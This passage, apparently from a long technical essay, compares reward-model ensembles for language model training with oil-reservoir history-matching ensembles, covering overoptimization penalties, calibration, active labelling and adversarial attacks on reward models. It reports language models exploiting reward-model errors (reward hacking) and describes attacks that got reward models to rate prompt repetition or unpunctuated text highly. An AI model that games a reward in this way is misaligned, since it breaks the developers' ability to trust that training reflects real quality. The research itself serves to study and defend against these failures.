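| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.8 |
| Close to 0 | −1 | Falls without limit |

At β = 1, Z = 0.8e⁻² + 0.2e¹ = 0.652, and −log 0.652 = 0.43. The two dissenting members receive 83% of the adversary's weight. The variance is 1.6 because Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by nine, one less than the number of members. Dividing by ten, as Coste and colleagues do, would change the penalised scores to 0.68 at β = 1 and −1.48 at β = 0.25.

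At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives the suspicious response a lower score than any member does. If all ten members gave another response −1.5, the variance penalty would rank that response above the suspicious one, although every member ranks it below. The exact formula can never do this, because it is a weighted average of the members' scores plus a term that is never negative.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula reacts strongly to a single low score when β is small. But five members also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of 71% even when the scores are normally distributed. A simple safeguard would be to use the variance penalty but never let the result fall below the lowest score.

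The formula does not determine β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning (the τ of the usual objective), which leaves one fewer setting to choose. In one comparison, however, Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 with λ = 0.1. With β = 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, which is 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues also allow β to be a multiple of the KL weight, but a developer would then have to choose the multiple.

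### Two experiments with five-member ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model. In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles using human labels, so they had no known true answer and relied on larger models as judges.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of quality | Gold reward model, 7 billion parameters | A larger reward model, and a separate language model prompted to compare responses |
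| Reward model parameters | 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion | 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion |
| Members per ensemble | Usually five | Five |
| What differs between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed |
| Label noise | None, or 25% of labels reversed | Whatever disagreement the human labels contain |
| Largest n in best-of-n selection | 12,500 | 64 |

Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels because human annotators often disagree on about that many. They trained five copies of one pretrained model on the same data with different seeds, so these ensembles had the accidental prior described earlier.

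In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when labels were noisy, as it does in the exploit example.

Coste and colleagues also trained the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing the final quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced the final quality considerably. Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

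They also tracked the variance among members during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when they optimised the mean, but by only about 20% when they added a variance penalty. Optimising the mean had therefore moved the language model towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Eisenstein and colleagues varied how the ensemble was built. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models from the same pretraining run, and a pretraining ensemble combines one from each of the five runs.

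In a test on summarising Reddit posts, reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, and the win rate measured how often that summary beat one from the original language model. With the largest reward models, and with ensembles averaging their members' scores, the win rate was 85.3% for an average single model, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for the pretraining ensemble. Varying the pretraining seed therefore brought more than half of the total gain. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score often fell for single models and fine-tuning ensembles. For pretraining ensembles, it fell only when the members were of the smallest size. The separate language model, which was not trained on the same preference data, detected more overoptimization. A judge trained on the same data probably shares some of the members' mistakes.

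Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally worse than the alternatives, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. But *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which gives each member its own linear layer on a shared network, favours the minimum. The amount of search may explain part of the difference. Selecting the best of 64 gives a KL divergence of 3.2, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500, and in the exploit example there is little for a cautious rule to correct at n = 64. Hahami and colleagues also suggest that the minimum does badly when an ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated, because it uses only one score.

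Even the pretraining ensembles had errors that all members shared. After reinforcement learning on the dialogue task, about half of the ensemble's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. The annotators had thus shown no preference for lists as such, although lists may go together with something they did like. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy on a third task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All members scored these changes as improvements, so the spread in their scores did not reveal the errors.

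### Variance penalties, merged models and Bayesian heads in 2025 and 2026

An ensemble of reward models needs more memory and computing than a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises this objection to variance penalties based on ensembles, including those whose members train only small add-on layers. Much of the later work therefore aims to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single model.

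One approach trains the reward model to predict its own variance. Hahami and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues that extends the Bradley–Terry model so that the network outputs a distribution of rewards. The wider the distribution, the lower the reward used in training. Training like this can teach a single network that annotators often disagree about a certain kind of answer. The network has more trouble learning that it has never seen a kind of answer, because no training example shows how wide the distribution should be for such answers. Other work from 2025 fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, and a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model.

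Merging averages the weights of several reward models into one model. For linear heads on the same features, the merged model's score is exactly the average of the members' scores, so merging reproduces the mean rule while running only one model. It also discards the disagreement between members, which the minimum and the variance penalty both use. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading information about the distribution for robustness. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on merging used only members with the same pretraining, and their own results suggest that such members are less diverse than those with different pretraining.

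A Bayesian linear head fits the unifying formula best because its uncertainty about a score is Gaussian, which makes the variance penalty exact. The size of the penalty still depends on the prior, as in the earlier example with correctness and length.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated how much a reward error distorts a language model's output. The model that maximises the usual objective multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/τ), apart from a constant. Overestimating a response's reward by one point therefore makes it 2.7 times too likely at τ = 1, relative to a correctly scored response, and 22,000 times too likely at τ = 0.1. They also proved that optimising the mean of n independently drawn reward models approaches the result of optimising the average reward over the distribution they are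 drawn from, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is wrong, adding reward models to the ensemble brings the result closer to the wrong target.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues left ensembles out of their experiments because they regarded the effect as well established, and Hahami and colleagues give a mathematical argument for their formula. These 2026 papers explain the earlier experiments but do not test ensembles of the much larger reward models now available.

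### The optimizer's curse in well planning

Engineers use history-matching ensembles to choose plans for an oil field as well as to predict what it will do, and a plan can look good because the models are wrong. Training a language model against an ensemble has a similar problem, because the language model moves towards whatever the ensemble overrates. Optimisation has so far looked like the main place where the oil template fails because the problem doesn't arise in prediction alone, where the rock doesn't change in response to the models' errors.

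A plan u sets where to drill and how fast to produce or inject. The engineer simulates it on each of the N members, calculates its net present value V (income minus costs, with later years discounted) and looks for the plan with the highest average:

J(u) = (1/N) Σ V(u, m_j)

This is robust optimisation, and it is the same as the mean rule for reward models. A risk-averse engineer can subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean. *Optimisation of decision making under uncertainty throughout field lifetime* (Arnold, Demyanov and colleagues, 2016) reports that many engineers carry one "most likely" model forward and optimise for that, which corresponds to using a single reward model. Commercial software now supports the ensemble approach. SLB's *Ensemble-based well placement optimization improves infill drilling decisions for Petoro* reports greater confidence and up to 60% less simulation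 work at the Norwegian company Petoro, but neither result measures whether the wells produced what the models forecast.

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the problem with choosing the highest estimate a name, the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their example of three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some simulated numbers but kept the finding that this shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

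The best option can still turn out worse than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) separates choosing the best option at each branch of a decision tree from estimating what the whole tree is worth. An inflated estimate hurts an oil company even if it has chosen the best plan, because it may have approved a project that will never repay its costs. A developer using a reward model loses nothing if the best response gets too high a score. Overoptimization does hurt the developer, because the search replaces good responses with bad ones.

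The standard remedy for the curse is to shrink each estimate towards the average of the options before choosing. With normal errors, the right factor is the ratio of variances that Gao and colleagues use for random reward error. More generally, suppose the estimate V̂(u) is the true posterior average for every plan u. If the engineer uses only the data to choose a plan û, then

E[V(û) | data] = V̂(û)

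so there is no disappointment on average, however many plans the engineer compares. The same holds for rewards. A correct posterior needs no pessimism, since its mean already gives the best choice for anyone who wants the highest expected reward. Hahami and colleagues even derive a version of their formula from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty raises the reward. The case for the minimum or a variance penalty therefore rests on distrust of the ensemble as a posterior. After the earlier findings about seeds and priors, such distrust seems reasonable for reward models.

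Even with a correct posterior, a finite ensemble overestimates the selected candidate on average. The average over N members has a sampling error equal to their spread divided by √N, and a search that compares many equally good candidates with independent errors will pick one with a large positive error. Under these assumptions, the expected overestimate is 0.5 times the members' spread for 4,400 well plans evaluated on 50 reservoir models, and 1.7 times for 12,500 responses scored by five reward models. Most of the difference comes from the number of members. Both figures are probably too high, because similar plans or responses have correlated errors.

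Engineers can check for this by simulating the winning plan on new members not used in the search. Eisenstein and colleagues did something similar when they chose responses with one reward model and scored them with others. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen responses lower than the selecting model did, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them much lower still. A developer who tested only on new fine-tuning seeds would therefore underestimate the problem.

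### How hard each search pushes

Reservoir and reward model studies differ less in the number of candidates they compare than one might expect. Arnold and colleagues needed fewer than 5,000 simulations to take a synthetic fractured field from first appraisal to decisions late in its life, because they grouped similar reservoir models and simulated one from the middle of each group. They cite a 2015 study by Shirangi and Durlofsky that used 220,000 simulations, enough to compare at most 4,400 plans if each were simulated on 50 ensemble members. Coste and colleagues compared 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and Gao and colleagues compared up to 60,000 per prompt. If the errors were normal and independent, the largest error would average 3.6 standard deviations among 4,400 candidates and 4.3 among 60,000.

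Reinforcement learning can search further than best-of-n selection because each step changes the language model that generates the next candidates. Most of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues stayed below a KL divergence of 150, which is many times the 8.4 of their largest best-of-n search. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Coste and colleagues calculated them differently and because reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, as Gao and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing search methods by KL, and found that the methods looked more alike when compared by the proxy score reached. Well planning can also build new candidates from earlier ones, as the swarm algorithm used by Arnold and colleagues does.

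A bigger difference is that physics limits how wrong a reservoir model can be about a plan. Every reservoir model conserves mass, so no plan can produce more oil than the model contains. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the gap between a learned reward and the true one can grow without bound, even when the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum. The search space is also larger for language models. A reservoir plan consists of well positions and a schedule of rates, while Coste and colleagues allowed answers of up to 256 tokens, which leaves far more room for an exploit that no annotator has seen.

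The amount of preference data limits how much search is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified problem in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. They proved that

gain in true reward ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and that number limits how far above average the best of them can be. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further doesn't raise the limit unless the developer also collects more comparisons, about 2.7 times as many for each additional unit of KL. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit by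 only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, single proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They chose among up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so this test barely distinguishes the two formulas, though the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. √M fitted much worse, at 0.803. Growth was also slow when random Bradley–Terry choices reversed about a third of the labels. A developer who doubles the amount of preference data should therefore allow only slightly more search.

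The oil industry's closest equivalent to a gold reward experiment is a benchmark that includes the decision as well as the forecast. *Results of the Brugge benchmark study for flooding optimization and history matching* (Peters, Arts and colleagues, 2010) describes such a benchmark on the synthetic Brugge field. The well positions were fixed, so participants had less freedom to exploit errors in their models than if they had been searching for new well locations.

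Oil companies can also correct their models as they drill. In the workflow of Arnold and colleagues, the engineer drills the chosen wells, adds the new measurements and updates the ensemble before making the next decision. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout training and left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers regularly collect new human labels. A developer could use the growing variance they measured under the mean rule to decide when new labels are needed. But variance would not have revealed the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because the ensemble members shared it. To catch that kind of error, the developer would also have to label some responses on which the members agree.

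## Tests on human preference data: calibrated uncertainty and the choice of new labels

Researchers who use a gold reward model can look up the true score of any response. Human preference data contain only choices, and a single choice can't show that a predicted probability of 70% was wrong, so researchers check the predictions over many comparisons. They also run a more practical test, in which they collect new labels where the members of an ensemble disagree. If disagreement shows where the existing data leave the reward uncertain, these labels should improve the reward model faster than labels collected at random.

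### Scoring uncertainty against recorded choices

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts comparisons into bins by predicted probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin with how often people made that choice:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |observed share in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

where n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b. Suppose a model predicts 70% for 600 comparisons and 90% for another 400, and people make the predicted choice 66% and 80% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.064. Swapping the two responses turns a prediction of 70% into one of 30%, so *RewardUQ* counts every comparison in both orders. A model that always answers 50% then has an error of zero, although it is useless.

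ECE also doesn't measure the spread among ensemble members, because it uses only the average prediction. In the earlier example with correctness and length, the wide and narrow ensembles both predict 88% for the familiar comparisons, and annotators agree 88% of the time. Both ensembles therefore have an ECE of about zero, although their variances for a long, wrong answer differ by a factor of 100.

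*RewardUQ* therefore also evaluates upper and lower bounds. Each response gets an interval around its score. The upper bound on the probability that people prefer y to y′ uses the top of the interval for y and the bottom of the interval for y′, and the lower bound does the reverse. If the scores are 2 and 0.5, each ±0.6, the prediction is 82% and the bounds are 57% and 94%. The bound error resembles ECE but counts only violations. If the upper bounds in a bin average 80%, they add to the error when people preferred y 85% of the time, but not when they preferred it 60% of the time. Bounds of 0% and 100% would therefore have zero error.

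To penalise such uninformative caution, *RewardUQ* also counts confident predictions, in which the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The prediction in the example is confident because the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1. With a margin of ±0.8, they would overlap. A confident mistake is a confident prediction that the recorded choice contradicts. Some confident mistakes arise because annotators disagree with each other. If 82% of people prefer the first response, a model that confidently and correctly favours it will still be counted as mistaken 18% of the time.

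A single ranking score combines the counts:

score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of each that are confident. A model with 800 true and 200 false predictions, confident in 480 and 40 of them respectively, scores 0.46. If it were confident in every prediction, it would score 0.40. At this accuracy, one confident false prediction lowers the score as much as 2.3 confident true predictions raise it. This penalty seems reasonable for sorting preference data but too lenient for optimisation, where one badly overrated response in a thousand can determine what the system returns.

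### Four methods on RewardBench

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of getting an interval.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer networks on the same fixed features |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small added weights throughout the language model, each with its own linear head |
| Dropout | 20 random masks, each of which switches off some of the features in one trained network |
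| Bayesian linear head | The formula for u(z) derived earlier, without members |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A response's reward is how much more likely training has made it.

The study trained each method on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The adapters and dropout took a lot of compute, so the study tried them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. It chose settings on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge, and tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

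The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the ensemble of small heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model often mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that keep the features fixed. Those two did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from a general-purpose model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

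The methods differed little in calibration. ECE was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, though the bound error rose sharply for small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. A low bound error is weak evidence that the intervals have the right width. For the Bayesian head, *RewardUQ* set the intervals at half a standard deviation either side of the mean, a range that holds only 38% of a Gaussian distribution. Intervals that narrow can still have a low bound error, because overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel.

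The main limitation the paper states is that it did not test the estimates in reinforcement learning, a deliberate choice made to judge them separately from the side effects of training. But a method that makes confident mistakes on 2% of RewardBench's fixed pairs could do well in this comparison and fail badly once training leads the model to produce responses like those in that 2%.

### An early negative result

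Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already tried to use ensemble disagreement to choose what to label. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all its weights on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries. The ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated.

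The ensemble then chose 4,096 training comparisons from a pool of 92,858. At each step it drew 16 at random and took the most informative according to one of several rules, such as the largest variance among the members' predictions. None of the rules did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

One of the rules picked the pair whose average prediction was closest to 50%, which doesn't distinguish between two situations. If all members predict 50%, they agree that the choice is a toss-up, and a label gives no information about which member is right. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is the same, but a label gives 0.53 bits of information about which half is right, calculated as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Choosing by variance does distinguish between these situations, but it also failed.

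To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from it. The rank correlation between the members' variance and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even the higher correlation explains only about 13% of the variation. They suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model were too alike, which fits the later finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that different pretraining seeds make better ensembles. They also pointed to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games, where a similar rule saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks. Ensemble members in such work usually don't share a pretrained model, because they are trained from scratch.

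The negative result may not generalize. Summarization is a narrow task, and the ensemble could choose only among existing pairs, which may have been about equally informative.

### Later attempts to beat random labels

Results from 2026 studies are mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a Kalman filter to track a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. With artificial labels that always favoured the better trajectory, its active version matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks. With crowdsourced human labels, no method did better with comparisons it selected than with random ones, and none predicted the annotators' choices well.

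*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for selecting preference pairs during DPO training of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule takes the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It gave no consistent gain in quality and made each round of selection and training about 20 times slower than random selection. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, that model lost 10 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average because some runs collapsed, but with selected pairs it lost almost none. The rule doesn't use an ensemble, so these results are only indirect evidence about ensemble disagreement.

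*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Thirty language models answered each prompt, an ensemble of small heads estimated the answers' scores, and a selection rule picked two answers for an AI judge to compare. The table shows gains over the starting model, on the RewardBench 2 benchmark for reward models and averaged over four other benchmarks for language models trained on the same pairs. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for language models as meaningful.

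| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain, reward model | Gain, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two likely candidates for the best answer | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 answers | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for reward models, and worse than random for language models. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap, meaning the predicted difference plus its uncertainty, did much better. With this rule or a close variant, language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from the size of the gap, since judging all 30 answers and pairing the best with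 the worst worked nearly as well. The ensemble made it possible to find such pairs by judging only two answers per prompt instead of 30.

Large gaps give clear labels, but a strong model's answer may be both more accurate and longer than a weak model's, in which case the labels don't separate correctness from length. This may partly explain why the fixed pair of Qwen models produced good language models but the worst reward model in the table. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of diversity in those pairs.

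*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a selection rule from experimental design theory and reports consistent improvements over earlier rules, both in reward model accuracy and in best-of-n selection. A well-designed rule can therefore help, but a developer should compare it with random selection before adopting it.

### Choosing the next measurement in an oil field

Oil companies have the same problem when they decide whether to shut in a well for a pressure test or track injected water. Engineers call this surveillance optimization. They start from the forecast that matters and estimate how much each possible measurement is likely to reduce the uncertainty in it.

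Le, in *Ensemble-Based Optimization for History Matching, Surveillance Optimization and Uncertainty Quantification*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Tulsa, shows how to estimate this before measuring anything. The engineer draws many reservoirs from the prior and simulates each one through the measurement period and on to the forecast date. Every simulation yields a pair: the data that the instruments would record, with noise added, and the forecast quantity J. The mutual information I between the two measures how much the data would reveal about J. If the problem is linear and Gaussian,

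I = log(σ_before/σ_after)

so the standard deviation of J falls to a fraction e^(−I) of its prior value.

Le tried this on a two-dimensional field with one water injector and four producers, forecasting total oil production after eight years and net present value. The table converts Le's estimates of I into the share of the prior standard deviation that would remain.

| Measurement | Total oil, 1 year of data | Total oil, 3 years of data | Net present value, 1 year of data |
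|---|---|---|---|
| Water rate | 67% | 57% | 88% |
| Position of the injected water | 60% | 43% | 80% |
| Pressure tests | 53% | 38% | 76% |
| Oil rate | 64% | 27% | 87% |

With three years of data, the oil rate is easily the best measurement for predicting total oil. Le uses net present value to illustrate how a different objective can favour different data, and pressure tests rank first in that case. But pressure tests also rank first for total oil when only one year of data is available, so the change in ranking here came from the length of the record rather than the objective.

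Measurements also provide overlapping information. Companies normally record the oil rate, so the value of another measurement depends on what it adds to that record. Over three years, adding pressure tests to the oil rate would narrow the expected range between the 10th and 90th percentiles only from 223,000 to 191,000 barrels. Two comparisons that separate the same features of a response would overlap in the same way, so scoring each candidate comparison on its own can waste labels.

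To check the shortcut, Le invented 100 possible truths and history-matched an ensemble to each, for seven combinations of measurements. This took 2.8 million simulations, while the shortcut took 10,000. Both methods ranked the four measurements in the same order, though the shortcut usually gave narrower ranges. On PUNQ-S3, the two methods gave similar ranges with measurements of the oil rate (3.8 and 3.9 million barrels, down from a prior range of 22.6 million), but their ranges differed more with measurements of the injected water's position (16.7 and 11.7 million).

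### Disagreement, forecasts and decisions

The oil method carries over to reward models quite directly. Let J be something the developer wants to know, such as how much better language model X is than language model Y. For a candidate comparison, each member of the ensemble gives a probability p that the annotator will prefer the first response, and each member also implies a value of J. Because a label has only two outcomes, the expected fall in the variance of J has an exact formula:

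Cov(p, J)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p̄ is the average of p and the covariance runs over the members. No retraining is necessary. Consider four equally plausible members and two candidate comparisons:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for comparison A | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Prediction for comparison B | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Advantage of X over Y | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

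The members disagree more about A, so a rule based on disagreement would choose A to label. But their predictions for A have no covariance with the advantage of X, so a label for A would not reduce the variance of J. A label for B would reduce it by 16%.

A label for B could also change the decision. At present X and Y look equally good. One answer to B would raise the expected advantage of X to 0.4 and the other would lower it to −0.4, so the developer's choice would depend on the answer, for an average gain of 0.2. Now suppose the ensemble members' estimates of X's advantage were 2, 2, 4 and 4. A label for B would still cut the variance by 16%, but the developer would choose X either way, so the label would be worth nothing for this choice. The value of information is the expected gain from the better decisions that the data allow, and a measurement is worth buying only if that gain exceeds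 its cost. Le's method goes only as far as the narrower forecast and does not calculate this gain.

A small ensemble makes such calculations unreliable. With 20 members, an irrelevant comparison will appear to explain about 5% of the variance of J by chance, and a search through thousands of candidates will favour those with the largest chance correlations. Le recommends at least 1,000 simulations just to estimate the spread of J. A Bayesian linear head avoids this problem because drawing another thousand sets of weights takes very little compute. Neither approach helps if the models cannot represent the truth. Yang, Dong and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration*, warn that the method may then keep selecting similar experiments, which random selection would avoid.

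### Searching for responses that split the reward models

All of these rules choose among existing responses, but a developer can also generate new ones to expose a reward model's errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, with a person reviewing each failure before it is added to the training data. It warned that the extra labels might cost too much.

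Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement in place of the reviewer. They train an attacking language model by reinforcement learning to maximise

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is another one. The attack counts only if R₁ rates the response above an ordinary one. With λ = 1 the attacker could settle for good responses that R₁ merely likes more than R₂ does, so Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, which pushes it towards responses that R₂ considers very bad. Erbaş and Christie proposed searching for reservoir models that fit the same history but forecast differently. Here the models stay fixed and the search looks for the inputs that divide them.

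The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the attacking response was worse in 100% of the sampled pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and the larger Nemotron model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

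Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 such responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response that was labeled as better, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Language models could be trained against the new reward models for two to three times as many steps before quality fell, although their peak quality rose only slightly. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and adding many more attacks made the results worse.

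In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation with the quality of the attacks (−0.70). The second correlation is partly a product of the test's design, because the attacker looked for responses that R₂ scored low. Still, the contrast may help explain why disagreement has been a poor guide to choosing which ordinary text to label, while penalties on it reduced overoptimization in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

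The automatic labels save money but can be wrong. For the largest model, the human judges did not consider the attacking response worse in about a fifth of the pairs, and training on those pairs would teach the reward model a preference that people do not have. Human labels would probably be worth their cost for a thousand or so responses selected using the reward models. As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the search can still miss a bad response that every reward model scores highly.

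## When every model in the ensemble is wrong in the same way

The reward models in an ensemble can all overrate the same response, just as reservoir models can all leave out the same physics. Model discrepancy is the error that remains even when a model has its best possible parameters. Ensemble members built on the same simulator or pretrained network are likely to share much of it.

### How much error the spread leaves out

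Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. Each error then consists of a common part with variance 0.8 and a separate part with variance 0.2. The common part shifts all members together, so the spread of ten members shows a variance of only 0.2. Averaging the ten reduces the separate parts to 0.02 but leaves the common part untouched, so the error variance of their mean is 0.82. For N members and a correlation of ρ,

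expected variance of the spread = 1 − ρ

error variance of the mean = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

The table applies these formulas to an ensemble of ten members. The last column assumes normal errors and an interval of 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean, with the standard deviation taken from the spread.

| Correlation | Variance of the spread | Error variance of the mean | How often the "80%" interval contains the truth |
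|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Nearly always |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 23% |

Some correlation between the members' errors is normal. If the truth and the members are all independent draws from one correct posterior, the errors have a correlation of exactly 0.5, because each is the difference between a member and the same truth. The spread becomes misleading when the correlation rises well above 0.5. Adding members does not fix this, since at a correlation of 0.8 the mean of even an infinite ensemble has 80% of a single member's error variance. The correlation cannot be calculated from the members alone, only by comparing the spread with the actual error of the mean on cases with a known answer.

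As Sargsyan (2015) put it in conference slides, "If the model has structural errors, more data does not help!" Extra data can even make matters worse, because the apparent error shrinks while the real error barely changes. Suppose an engineer averages 100 readings, each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The standard error of the average appears to be 1/√100 = 0.1. If all the readings also share a bias with a standard deviation of 0.5, the real error is √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51. With 10,000 readings, the apparent error falls to 0.01, but the real one is still 0.50. No number of these readings can give a more accurate average than four unbiased ones would.

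Different data can help. Taking ten readings from each of ten instruments with separate biases would reduce the real error to 0.19. Whether a similar approach works for preference data depends on where the bias comes from. Hiring more annotators averages out their personal quirks, but it doesn't remove a preference for long answers that most people share.

### Imperfect reservoir simulators

Standard history matching assumes that some choice of parameters would reproduce the field data to within measurement error. According to JPT, that assumption fails for real fields, and the industry still tends to understate uncertainty despite better simulators and algorithms. SPE 175121, the paper JPT summarises, examined what happens when the simulator is realistic but inaccurate. It shows 512 forecasts of total oil, gas and water, drawn from a posterior with an adjusted data constraint, beside the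 results of a known truth case.

The example with 100 readings shows why it is sensible to adjust the data constraint. Raising the assumed error variance of each reading from 1 to 26 would give their average the correct variance of 0.26. But this correction is crude, because 200 readings would need a variance of 51 each. It also discards good information, because the shared bias cancels from the difference between two readings, leaving that difference as accurate as it would be without the bias. A full covariance matrix, with 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.25 everywhere else, gives the correct variance for both the average and the differences.

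Rammay, Elsheikh and Chen (2019), in *Quantification of prediction uncertainty using imperfect subsurface models with model error estimation*, built a matrix of this general kind from simulations. They ran an accurate reservoir model and a coarser one that needed less computation from the same starting properties, for many draws from the prior, and summarised the differences in output as a few typical error curves. They then used ES-MDA to estimate both the coarse model's permeabilities and how much of each curve to add, and included whatever the curves could not describe in the data error. When they left out the error curves, the permeabilities took extreme values and the posterior was biased. Including them nearly removed the bias, improved forecasts of data held back from the fit and made repeated runs of ES-MDA agree better. The method needs an accurate model for comparison, at least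 before the matching begins.

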